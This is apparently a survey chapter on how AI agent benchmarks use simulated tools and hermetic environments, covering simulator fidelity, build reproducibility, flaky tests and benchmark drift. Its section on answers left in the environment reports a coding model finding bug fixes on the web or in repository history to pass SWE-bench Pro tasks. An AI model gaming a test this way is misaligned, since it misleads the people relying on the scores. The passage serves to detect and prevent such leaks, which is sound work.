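*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repaired ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents used thousands of public online tools. In a test of the original tools, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. The repaired version put a server between the agent and the tools. The server stored replies by the tool's name and the exact content of the request. If it had no saved reply, it tried the real tool, and if that failed, it had GPT-4 make up an answer. It then saved the new reply, real or invented, for next time.

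The share of requests with a saved reply depended heavily on whose requests had filled the store. It was about 97% for agents whose earlier calls had contributed, and between 76% and 91% for agents with newer models. It was about 12% when the store held only the original benchmark's replies. A version of the store with 91.6% of the final entries covered only about 35% of requests, probably because the missing entries came from the most recent runs of the same tasks.

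Saving invented answers beside real ones keeps scores stable, but it makes those guesses a permanent part of the benchmark. The saved replies also don't reflect the agent's earlier actions, so an agent that repeated a request after changing something would get the old reply, which matters for a ledger but not for a search tool. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Notation Matters* (2026) ran agents on it with both the saved replies and the GPT-4 fallback. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a replacement for the fallback on real requests and replies.

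Newer designs handle missing replies more carefully. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan trips for groups, calls them "unavoidable" because agents vary details such as how they write a city's name. When a reply is missing, a language model writes one based on the eight most similar saved requests. The system logs this reply separately and never adds it to the main store. Researchers can later send the logged requests to the real tools and add the real replies.

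*Firefly* (2026) replays saved output instead of inventing replies. Its system finds the saved calls most similar to the agent's request, and a language model judges whether any of them means the same thing, for example because the two differ only in a plural. If one does, the agent receives its saved output unchanged; otherwise, it receives an error. In evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real output.

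This is the fail-fast rule applied to a recording. It keeps false information out of the agent's training, but if the agent takes a sensible route that nobody took during the recording, it gets an error where the real tool would have helped. *MCP-Atlas* criticizes benchmarks that score an agent by comparing its steps with a reference, because they penalize valid alternative solutions. A strict replay may do the same, even if the grader looks only at the final answer.

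A fake that computes its replies can answer requests that nobody recorded, and engineers can still use recordings to check it. *ClawsBench* (2026) does this for simulated versions of office services such as Google Calendar, comparing their replies with those captured from real accounts. Many of the mismatches were small. For example, a fake might return a whole record after an update where the real service returns only part of it, or include an empty field that the real service leaves out. Others were more serious, such as wrong rules for how an action changes the stored data.

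The builders keep a log of surprising behaviour in the real services, with 65 entries so far. They also list two differences between their test doubles and the real services that they chose not to fix. In one, agents reach document comments through Google Docs, while the real service handles them through Google Drive. An agent that learned the wrong address would fail on the real service, but anyone who reads the list can expect this.

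### Probing real tools to build a simulator

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured how much a simulator improves when its builders study the real service as well as its documentation. Their benchmark tests agents on applications tied to personal accounts, such as Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark. They couldn't give every researcher access to real accounts, so they built local copies of the tools in four steps.

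1. They set up the real tools with test accounts, and people wrote valid requests for each tool. A language model then added more.
2. Another model altered valid requests to make them fail. It used the wrong type of value, left out a required field, exceeded a numerical limit, or combined values that contradicted each other.
3. They sent all these requests to the real tools and saved the replies. A model checked whether each failure was a proper error message or an unrelated breakdown, and they kept only the verified calls.
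4. A language model read the saved calls and wrote a Python program for each tool. These programs share a file of users, calendars, events and messages, so an event that an agent creates is still there later. A tool refuses to add an event to a calendar that doesn't exist.

To test the result, Wang and colleagues took 50 real calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before replaying each call, they recreated the data the real tool had held, so that a simulator wouldn't fail just because a user was missing. A language model judged from each reply whether the request had been carried out, because Lark's tools sometimes report success but put an error in the body of the message. For comparison, they ran the same test on simulators that a model had written from the documentation alone.

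| | Written from documentation | Built from probing |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that also succeeded in the simulator | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Real failures that also failed in the simulator | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Agreement overall | 58% | 94% |

The documentation-only simulator did barely better than the 50% it would have scored by accepting everything. It rejected more than half of the valid requests, often because the model had made up restrictions. It also accepted 8 invalid ones, which Wang and colleagues consider the more harmful mistake. Probing reduced these false acceptances to one and brought the wording of the replies much closer to Lark's, while the documentation-only simulator tended to produce generic error messages.

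These results support probing over reading the manual, but they don't show that the simulators are 94% faithful. The test counts a simulated reply as correct if it succeeds or fails as the real one did, even if the details are wrong. A simulated ledger that refunded $4 instead of $40 could pass. *MIRAGE* (2026), which simulates services for ordinary software tests, uses a stricter standard. It scores a whole sequence of calls and requires every reply to have the right status code and structure. It also checks the values that the calling program reads, such as an error message or a converted amount of money.

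The test also covered only one application, with 14 of the benchmark's 78 tools for personal accounts. Wang and colleagues don't state whether they kept the 50 test calls separate from those the model had as input when it wrote the programs. If they didn't, the simulators may do worse on unfamiliar requests, which matter most with agents.

### What 94% means over a whole task

The formula for several doubles also applies to several calls to one simulator. If each of *n* calls is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong outcome is 1 − *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.94 and *n* = 10, this is about 46%. For the simulators written from documentation, it is more than 99%.

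The 46% is only illustrative, because Wang and colleagues chose a sample in which half the calls fail. Real agents probably produce a different mix, which would change the figure because the simulator was wrong on 8% of the real successes and 4% of the real failures. At those rates, the chance of at least one wrong outcome in ten calls is about 57% if all ten should succeed and 34% if all ten should fail.

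The sample is also small. With 47 correct out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%, which puts the chance that ten calls are all correct between about 19% and 83%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If one tool's program contains a false restriction, every run that needs that tool may hit it, while other runs never do. An agent can recover from some errors, such as when the simulator refuses a valid request once but accepts it in another form.

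### Probing the payment service

The shop's engineers could probe the payment service by altering requests as Wang and colleagues did. This would show them how the service responds to a missing charge number or a refund larger than the charge. Invalid requests mostly cost little, because a refused refund moves no money, but the engineers should use their own card in case the service accepts a request they expected it to refuse.

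It might not lead them to the pending refund, because every field in that request is valid and the service rejects it only for what somebody did an hour earlier. To find such cases, the engineers have to vary the state of the account as well as the request, for example by sending the same refund before, during and after another one.

If the fake ledger logs every request it can't handle, the engineers can see what the agent tries to do that they didn't expect. They can send the most common of these requests to the real service from their test order, copy the service's behaviour into the ledger, and add each request to the contract test.

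## Language models as simulated tools

The shop's engineers have to write code for every kind of request their fake ledger accepts. A language model can simulate the payment service without that code and answer requests that nobody expected, which suits builders who need thousands of tools. But it can write a convincing reply to a refund request without recording the refund accurately.

### What the simulator sees

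A simulator of this kind is mostly a prompt. In *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents on long chains of tool calls, the prompt contains the task, the user's request, the most recent calls and replies, the tool's name and description, and the arguments the agent supplied. The model must return only what the tool would return, and a short program strips out any explanation it adds.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its small simulator a longer prompt. The model first checks that the agent's call is well formed, that the tool exists, and that every required argument is present and has the right type. If a check fails, it returns an error message. Otherwise, it invents a result that agrees with its earlier replies and contains realistic details, such as a plausible file name instead of "file1.txt". Yue and colleagues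 rely less on the model, since they handle some requests with rules and saved answers.

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) also include one worked example of a similar task in the prompt. In their illustration, an agent requests an airline customer's details, which the worked example doesn't contain. The model takes what it can from earlier reservation details and invents plausible values for the remaining fields, such as the date of birth.

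None of these three prompts contains a database. A refund is recorded only as a line in the transcript, and the model has to infer from it what the ledger should now contain. *PhGPO* also shortens the history, so an early refund may drop out of the prompt during a long task.

The prompts can also contain information that the real service wouldn't have. Tang and colleagues, for example, include the user's ultimate goal in the simulator's prompt. A real payment service isn't told which charge a customer is complaining about, but a simulator given that information may return replies that point to the right charge, making the task easier than the real one.

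### Predicting what one call does

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict the effect of a tool call. The researchers started with 191 small Python environments, including a system for managing mutual funds. An agent used the tools while a program recorded each call, its reply, and the stored data before and after. They then chose 400 calls from 167 of the environments. The tools had actually run, so the correct result of every call was known.

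For each tool call, a model received the exact stored data, or state, from before the call, along with the call itself and the tool's source code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The reply counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly, and the changes counted as correct only if applying them produced exactly the same state as the real tool. The test was easier than normal use in one respect, because a simulator usually has to reconstruct the state from the transcript.

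The table gives the lowest and highest scores among seven models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.

| Changes the call should make | Number of calls | Reply correct | State correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 13–82% | 9–18% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |
| All calls that change something | 300 | 12–82% | 10–23% |

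The models almost never invented a change when a call should have changed nothing. When a call should have changed something, even the best model got the state right less than a quarter of the time. The models got 36–72% of single-change calls right, but none got more than 4% of five-change calls right.

One tool checks a one-time password and should update five fields in three parts of the data, including the time of the check. All seven models got the state wrong, and none predicted the time correctly. Another tool records the return of borrowed equipment. Only GPT-5.4 updated all four main fields correctly, but it gave the new log entry the wrong identifier.

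The models' outputs also contradicted their prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the data listed it as in progress. Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. Three of the four labeled ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reported duplicates within one minute, although the observations were more than 11 days apart. A simulated payment service could similarly reject a valid refund by applying a rule that the payment company doesn't have.

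### A correct reply with a wrong record

An agent can notice a strange refusal, but it can't notice a wrong record if the reply looks right. Liu and colleagues report that, in calls that should make at least three changes, 50–64% of the wrong states came with a correct reply for GPT-5.4, Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM-5.

Their tables imply an even higher share. GLM-5 gave the correct reply to 198 of these 250 calls but the correct state for only 42. At most 42 of the correct replies came with a correct state, so at least 156 of its 208 wrong states (75%) came with a correct reply. The same calculation gives minimums of 61% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek and 69% for GPT-5.4.

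Suppose a simulator keeps a ledger for the refund task, and the agent correctly requests a $40 refund on the second charge. The simulator then makes a mistake that was common among models in the benchmark, leaving out new records when a call should both edit existing records and add new ones.

| | Before the refund | Correct result | Simulator's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the agent | | Refund accepted | Refund accepted |
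| Second charge | Paid | Refund pending | Refund pending |
| List of refunds | Empty | One refund of $40 | Empty |
| Activity log | Two charges | Two charges and a refund | Two charges |

The agent correctly emails the customer that her money is on its way. If the grader looks for one refund in the ledger, it finds none and marks the attempt as a failure. In reinforcement learning, the agent would learn to avoid the correct behaviour.

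The grader could make the opposite mistake if it checks only the second charge. An agent that requests the refund twice may get two acceptances and leave the ledger in the same state as an agent that requests it once. The transcript would show the second request, but a grader that relies on the transcript can't use the ledger to check whether the replies were right.

### How much the benchmark exaggerates the problem

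Exact matching makes the simulators look worse than they may be in practice. One wrong timestamp makes the whole state wrong, and a model can't work out the current time from source code. Liu and colleagues analysed six of the models and found that 23–28% of the wrong states after three or more changes involved a value that exists only when the tool runs. Even if those states had no other errors, the models would have been right on only about 30–42% of these calls. Some of the other errors may not matter either. If the refund agent never reads the activity log, a missing entry won't affect what it does.

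The original test has only 20 calls that should fail and only four that should make 12 changes. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a larger test with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The models got the state right for 53–81% of calls with one change, 1–6% with five and 6–24% with seven. In the original test, a similar rise in accuracy came from repetitive changes, such as blocking consecutive dates in a booking calendar, so the number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty.

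The main test ran with reasoning off, so the models didn't work through the code before answering. An appendix reports the results with reasoning on, and the main finding holds. With reasoning on, the models got the state right for 99–100% of calls that don't change it and 19–25% of calls that do. DeepSeek improved from 10% to 19% on calls that change the state, while the other models moved by less than three percentage points.

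Reasoning did make Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors harder to notice. With it off, the model usually returned a bare message without the surrounding structure, so a program could have spotted the faulty replies. With it on, its replies to state-changing calls were exactly right 61% of the time, up from 12%, but it got the state right only 20% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 recorded calls from other environments. It got the state right for 27% of the state-changing calls, slightly better than the best of the seven larger models, but for only 2% of the calls that made five changes. Newer models may do better. Three-quarters of the benchmark's calls change the state, but Shi and colleagues found that most tools in existing training sets only look things up, so an agent trained on those sets would encounter the worst errors less often.

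### Training on simulated tools and testing on working ones

Agents can learn from simulated tools despite these errors. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 and o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, about 5,000 customer-service conversations. The models wrote 90,000 new ones, including the tools' replies, without running any tools. Li and colleagues then trained open models on the new conversations and tested them on τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop using tools written in ordinary code.

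Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 23.8% before training, 35.7% after training on only the original conversations, and 49.3% after training on the new ones. Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with o4-mini simulating the tools and judging whether each attempt succeeded, which raised the score to 51.0%. The same process helped more on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks, where it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.6% to 49.6%. These comparisons show that the simulated data helped, but not whether working tools would have helped more.

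To compare it with their own method, Tang and colleagues later retested the Qwen3-8B agent that Li and colleagues had released. On τ²-Bench, the agent scored 38% on airline tasks, compared with 24% for the original model. But it did worse than the original on retail tasks (35% versus 43%) and telecom tasks (4% versus 16%). The two teams probably used different test set-ups, because they also reported different scores for the original model. Even so, the retest suggests that the benefit may be narrow.

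Ren and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each of three tools, they trained one agent on their simulator and another on the real tool. The first tool was a commercial web search service. The second, which retrieves passages relevant to a question, was unlike anything in the simulator's training data. The third checks programs for graphics chips, and they gave the simulator extra training for it. They then tested both search agents and both retrieval agents on the real tools.

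| Tool | Score before training | Best score with the simulator | Best score with the real tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.328 | 0.418 | 0.424 |
| Retrieval | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Checker for graphics programs | 0% | 5% | 8% |

Each checker score is the share of tasks on which the agent wrote a correct program at least as fast as the reference version. Using the simulator cut the time per training step to about a sixth for web search, and the time for the whole training run to about an eleventh for graphics programs.

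The retrieval agent improved for about 40 steps and then collapsed as errors accumulated. When Ren and colleagues used the simulator for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the remaining 70, the agent did about as well as one trained only on the real tool. The shop could similarly start with a simulator and then switch to its fake ledger, which costs nothing per call.

Ren and colleagues gave the simulator the correct answers during training, which limits what the search and retrieval results show, because a simulator with the answer can return a helpful page for almost any sensible search. All three tools also only return information, so the experiments don't test whether an agent can learn to issue refunds from a simulator that doesn't reliably record them.

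Tang and colleagues provide some evidence on tools that change things. They took a model that could barely use tools, trained it separately on two sets of simulated tools, and tested it on a standard benchmark of tool use. On the benchmark's longer tasks, it scored 7.9% after training on their usual set, mostly public web services, and 1.0% after training on tools that keep state. On the simplest tasks, it scored 84% and 75%, respectively. The set of tools that keep state was also much smaller, so state may not be the only reason for the difference.

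Another language model also rated the simulations from 1 to 5. It gave the simulated tools that keep state 4.8 and the usual ones 3.8, although the agent learned less from the tools that keep state. A judge that reads transcripts can tell whether a reply is plausible, but it has no real ledger to check the reply against.

With Qwen3-8B, the full method raised the score on the longer tasks from 39.9% to 46.4%. An agent trained in environments built from code reached 44.5%, but its training took 170 hours instead of 30. Simulated tools were therefore about as useful as coded ones on this benchmark. The gains on τ²-Bench were two or three percentage points, well within the margin of error.

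A better simulator doesn't always produce a better agent. When Tang and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter simulator with a model about 50 times larger, Qwen3-8B's score on the longer tasks fell from 46.4% to 41.3%. They suggest that compressing the larger model to save memory may have weakened it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that simulator quality did matter in a comparison of two simulators. The researchers trained a model on simulated versions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. With their own simulator, which had not trained on OpenClaw, the model's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

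### Running the same agent in both settings

A higher score after training shows that an agent learned something useful. To measure how well an agent's score in a simulator predicts its score with the real tools, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks in both settings.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses a language model to simulate two text-based games, one about household tasks and the other about science experiments. The paper measures how often an agent succeeds in the real game and in the simulated one, then replays the actions from the simulated run in the real game.

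With a simulator that used only a prompt, the agent succeeded more often in the simulated games, but substantially fewer of its action sequences worked in the real ones. The simulator could allow an impossible action and then stay consistent with that mistake, so the agent reached its goal in a situation that could never arise in the real game. The researchers' own simulator, which reconstructs the game's rules, rejected more actions. This sometimes lowered the agent's success rate but made it a better guide to the real game.

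The "real" environments in this experiment are games that run as code. Ren and colleagues used a live search service, but they didn't report how their agents scored on the same tasks with the simulator. None of these studies compares an agent's success on the same tasks with a simulated service and with a live one that changes records.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists four ways simulated and real settings can differ: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how those actions change the state, and how its work is scored. The training results suggest that language models simulate observations and actions well enough to teach an agent which tool to call and how to read the reply. *EnvSimBench* shows that they are much worse at simulating changes of state, which matter most for refunds.

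The shop could therefore use a language model for the parts of the task that keep no records, such as a customer's answers to the agent's questions, and implement the ledger in code. If the engineers also want a model to simulate the payment service, they can replay the agent's requests on the fake ledger after each simulated trial. If the simulator accepts a refund that the ledger refuses, they can send the same request to the real service from their test order to see which is wrong.

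## What it takes to keep an environment hermetic

The shop's container for the refund task is hermetic only if no undeclared input can change the result. Researchers have checked how often this holds, first in software builds and more recently in benchmarks for AI agents, and found undeclared inputs even in projects that had set out to avoid them.

### Bazel projects that depend on the host machine

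Projects that use Bazel make a good test because their developers chose a tool meant for hermetic builds. For *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan (2024) built 70 open-source Bazel projects on a Linux machine and recorded 150 million file-system calls, such as those that open a file or run a program. When a build used a file that neither Bazel nor the project managed, they traced the file to the Linux package that had installed it.

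None of the 70 builds was fully hermetic. The projects used 11,325 packages between them, and 2,439 of these (22%) came from the host machine. Bazel supplied 83% of the libraries but only 54 of the 733 tools (7%) that the builds ran, such as compilers.

Engineers seldom think of some of these tools as inputs. Of the 394 host tools that the projects used directly, 71.9% were general Linux utilities such as tar, which packs files together, and grep, which searches them. Zheng and colleagues also classed 38.1% as programming-language tools, so the two groups seem to overlap.

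For the language tools, the default settings mattered most. Bazel's standard rules for Python use whichever copy of Python is on the machine, and only one of the 13 projects with these rules had changed that default. The rules for Go download a fixed version, and only one of 24 projects had switched to the machine's copy.

About 29% of the projects used something other than Bazel to control host packages, such as a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a Docker image. Most of these projects didn't specify package versions, so a rebuild could install newer ones.

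The study measured how exposed the builds are, not how often they go wrong. A new version of grep, for example, will rarely change the finished program. On GitHub's standard build machines, the tools that projects took directly from the host typically changed at most once in three years, while the libraries changed about ten times.

### Common leaks

Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?*, a guide by engineers who have worked on clients' Bazel builds, lists the usual causes:

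- Some steps run outside the sandbox, either because an engineer labelled them that way or because Bazel gives them to a helper program that it keeps running to save time. One client struggled with a build that failed because the compiler picked up a file from a different build on the same machine.
- Steps can inherit environment variables from the developer's machine.
- Some rules search the machine for a compiler instead of downloading a fixed one.
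- Engineers can have Bazel run a program before each build and write its output, such as the time, into the result.
- The code that fetches packages runs outside the sandbox and may compile parts of a package with the host's compiler.
- Archives, such as zip files, usually record dates and list their contents in an order that can vary.

To find leaks, Tweag recommends building the project from scratch in two different environments, having Bazel log every step, and comparing the logs. Engineers still have to guess which differences between the environments might matter.

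Bazel 9 closes one of these gaps by default. According to VirtusLab's *Hermeticity Settings*, earlier versions passed the developer's own search path, the list of folders where the machine looks for programs, to every build step. Two developers with different paths therefore got different cache keys for the same code. Bazel 9 gives everyone the same path.

Bazel's sandbox still allows network access by default. According to *sandbox*, the developers' note on the change, they chose this default to avoid a slowdown from a bug in the Linux kernel. Engineers can switch the network off, but a build may then succeed even if one of its steps needs the network. The sandbox settings aren't part of the cache key, so Bazel may reuse a result it stored while the network was on. VirtusLab therefore recommends one build with every cache empty. Some suppliers of agent sandboxes also allow network access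 by default. E2B, for example, gives every sandbox outbound internet access unless the customer restricts it.

### A build that contains today's date

A build's output can change even if every file it reads stays the same. VirtusLab's *Non-Determinism Sources* gives the example of a one-line Bazel rule that saves the output of the `date` command in a file. Bazel stores the file and reuses it, so the build looks stable. When the stored copy expires or an engineer rebuilds from scratch, the file contains a new date. The sandbox can't prevent this because the command reads the clock, which isn't a file.

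Random numbers and process numbers have the same effect, as do programs that list files in whatever order the disk returns them. Removing this variation can take a lot of work. Tweag's engineers ran Coverity, a commercial program that searches code for bugs, inside Bazel. Coverity saves its findings in a small database along with times, process numbers and the machine's name.

The engineers overwrote these fields until two runs produced the same data, but the files still differed because editing a database in place leaves its layout irregular. They got identical files only by exporting the data and loading it into a new database. Bazel could then reuse earlier results, and an analysis that had taken more than 12 hours each night became one of the checks on every proposed change.

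### How many builds come out identical

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann tested Nix, which is stricter than Bazel, by rebuilding 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of Nix's main collection, dated 2017 to 2023. More than 99% still built. The share that was bit-for-bit identical to the copies the project had stored at the time ranged from 69% to 91%, excluding June 2020, and rose over the period.

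One update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, cut the share of reproducible Python packages to 6% until a later fix restored it. About 15% of the packages that differed when rebuilt contained the build date. Many repairs seem to have been accidental. Of 100 fixes that the researchers examined, 76 were routine updates, and they found no mention of reproducibility in 93.

The rebuilds relied on Nix's public archive, which still held the source code and tools for every package. The 99% figure therefore shows that old software builds reliably if somebody has kept all of its inputs.

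Since May 2026, Debian, one of the oldest versions of Linux, has automatically blocked new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported at the time that more than 98% of the packages for the next release came out identical when rebuilt.

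Ordinary Docker recipes do much worse. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tried to rebuild 5,298 images less than two years after GitHub projects had built them in 2023. Only 72% still built, and none had the same hash as the original. Of the 1,096 pairs of old and new images whose packages could be compared, only 70 had exactly the same versions.

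*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub projects with Dockerfiles. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were bit-for-bit reproducible. Changing the build settings raised that share to about 21%.

If a team publishes only the Dockerfile for an agent environment, other people will probably build a different environment from it, so somebody has to keep the finished image available.

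### Flaky tests at Google

Flaky tests can fail without a reason in the code. Micco (2016) wrote on the Google Testing Blog that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time.

A low rate of random failure can produce many false alarms because real faults are rare. Suppose a change runs 1,000 tests and breaks three of them. If 15 others fail by chance, 15 of the 18 new failures (83%) are false. Google's engineers were removing flakiness about as fast as new flaky tests appeared.

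A later post on the Google Testing Blog reported that around 63,000 tests, under 2% of the total, had a flaky run in a given week. This isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 16%, because a test that fails by chance once a year counts in the 16% but usually not in the weekly figure. The post also reported that larger tests were much more likely to be flaky, whether size meant memory use, program size or number of libraries. Agent tasks resemble these larger tests, since a single attempt may start several servers, install packages and run for hours.

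### Benchmarks that changed after publication

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had such problems even though its builders tried to prevent them by reviewing its 89 tasks before release and pinning an image for each one. The agents had internet access, and nine tasks depended on outside material that later changed, according to the notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 12. The audit found 28 tasks that needed repair, nearly a third of the benchmark. In 16 of these, the instructions did not match the tests, and eight had set-up faults, such as too little memory, time or processor capacity. Some tasks had more than one problem.

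After the repairs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 12 points higher, the largest gain among the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested. Most of the big improvements came from tasks with faulty instructions or tests, so drift accounts for only part of the gain. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking, so a developer comparing agents would have learned much the same from either version, but the old version understated how often the best agents succeed.

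Drift can also raise a score. On a document-formatting task, a broken build left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong solutions. Once the grader worked, the average success rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Buchanan and colleagues had language models inspect the tasks, and the cheaper models often disagreed about which ones had drifted. A simpler check, in which a program rebuilds each task and runs its known-correct reference solution, worked better. If that solution fails, something other than the agent has changed. This check can't detect a grader that has begun to accept everything, so engineers also need to run a solution they know is wrong.

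Running many tasks at once causes a related problem. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the sites supplying packages for Terminal-Bench 2.0 limited requests, which made some tasks fail. The number of failures therefore depended partly on how many tasks ran at the same time. The same problem occurred on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents fix real bugs from open-source programs. Its packages and test files had also changed over time.

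Public websites are even harder to pin. The first Terminal-Bench included a task that involved downloading a YouTube video. According to Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, its builders dropped the task from version 2.0 because it was not reproducible.

### Memory, processors and time

An environment with identical files on two machines can still give different scores if one machine has more memory. Gian Segato of Anthropic noticed that the company's Terminal-Bench results didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

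The cause was how Anthropic enforced memory and processor limits. Container software has two settings, an amount it guarantees and a limit at which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a brief rise in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's sandboxes allowed such rises.

In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Segato ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% with strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate barely changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose faster than crashes fell, and the model scored 6 points higher with no limit than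 with strict limits.

The extra resources made the tasks easier. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the calculations themselves and need far less memory. Memory limits are partly a source of noise and partly a feature of the task.

The effect is smaller on less demanding work. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Segato advises builders to set the guarantee and the limit separately, close enough together that the score is about the same at both, and to publish the figures. Until that is standard, he would distrust any lead of less than 3 points between agents run on different set-ups.

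Time limits also affect scores. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with two different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and one scored about 20 points higher at the standard time limit. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long, so the lower-scoring harness was mainly slower. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and the best models rarely run out of time.

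### Answers left in the environment

Builders of coding benchmarks often take a bug that somebody has already fixed, restore the program to its earlier state and ask an agent to fix the bug again. Programmers keep a project's history in a folder alongside the code. If the builders copy that whole folder, it can contain the later commit that fixed the bug, and the agent may be able to find the fix there.

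In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that his team at Cursor, which makes a coding program, had a language model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and searched the project's history for it in 9%. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix.

The team then deleted the history before each attempt, restored it only for scoring, and blocked the network except for an approved list of package sites.

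| Agent or model | Score with open access | Score with history and network sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus lost 14 points, far less than the share of fixes it had looked up. Evidently it could solve most of those tasks without help or remembered the fixes from training. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so the benchmark leaked very little with one generation of models and much more with the next. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as documentation on the web. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from their images.

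A fix on the web is an undeclared input, and cutting off the network removes it. But the history folder is part of the image and has a fixed hash, so every agent can find the same answer in it on every machine. An environment that contains this folder can be hermetic and still measure the wrong thing, so builders have to check the contents of what they pin.

Smaller clues matter as well. On one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, using the copy installed in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Pinning jq to a 2019 version would have removed the clue.

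### How much noise false failures add

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and 2% of attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. A run will then have 10 false failures on average. If these failures are independent, their standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1 tasks, which is 0.6 percentage points of the score. Most runs will have between 4 and 16 false failures.

Some false failures don't change the agent's score, because it would have failed those tasks anyway. An agent that can solve 60% of the tasks loses about six tasks, or 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Independent false failures mostly lower every score by a similar amount.

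Failures with a common cause are much worse. Suppose instead that 50 of the tasks download packages from one site, which is down during one run in five. The average is still 10 false failures per run, but four runs out of five have none and the fifth has 50. The standard deviation is 20 tasks, or 4 points. An engineer who tested a new agent during an outage could easily conclude it was much worse than the old one.

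An agent's results can still vary between runs in a fixed environment because the model itself is random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models with two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word.

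The standard deviations of independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the model contributes 1.5 points and the false failures 0.6, the total is √(1.5² + 0.6²), or about 1.6. Removing every independent false failure would therefore reduce the variation only from 1.6 points to 1.5. Repeating runs helps more, because it reduces the standard deviation of the difference between two agents from about 2.3 points with one run each to 1.0 with five. Without repeated runs, a 2-point improvement is hard to distinguish from chance.

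### A checklist for the refund task

The shop's engineers can protect the refund task against most of these faults.

| What to control | In the refund task | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Keep the finished image and refer to it by hash | A rebuild installs newer software |
| Packages | Pin the payment package and everything it needs, and install it all in advance | A package site changes a file or limits requests during a trial |
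| Network | Switch it off inside the container | The agent or the package uses an outside service that nobody listed |
| Clock | Start every trial an hour after the double charge | The order gets older every day |
| Data | Load the same orders, charges and empty mailbox each time, and check them for answers | An earlier refund or an employee's note shows the agent what to do |
| Simulated customer | Fix the model version, prompt and settings | A new version gives the agent more or less help |
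| Resources | Set a guaranteed amount and a higher limit for memory and processors, and a generous time limit | A busy machine ends a good attempt |
| Control runs | Rerun a scripted solution and an unchanged agent | A change in the environment looks like a change in the agent |
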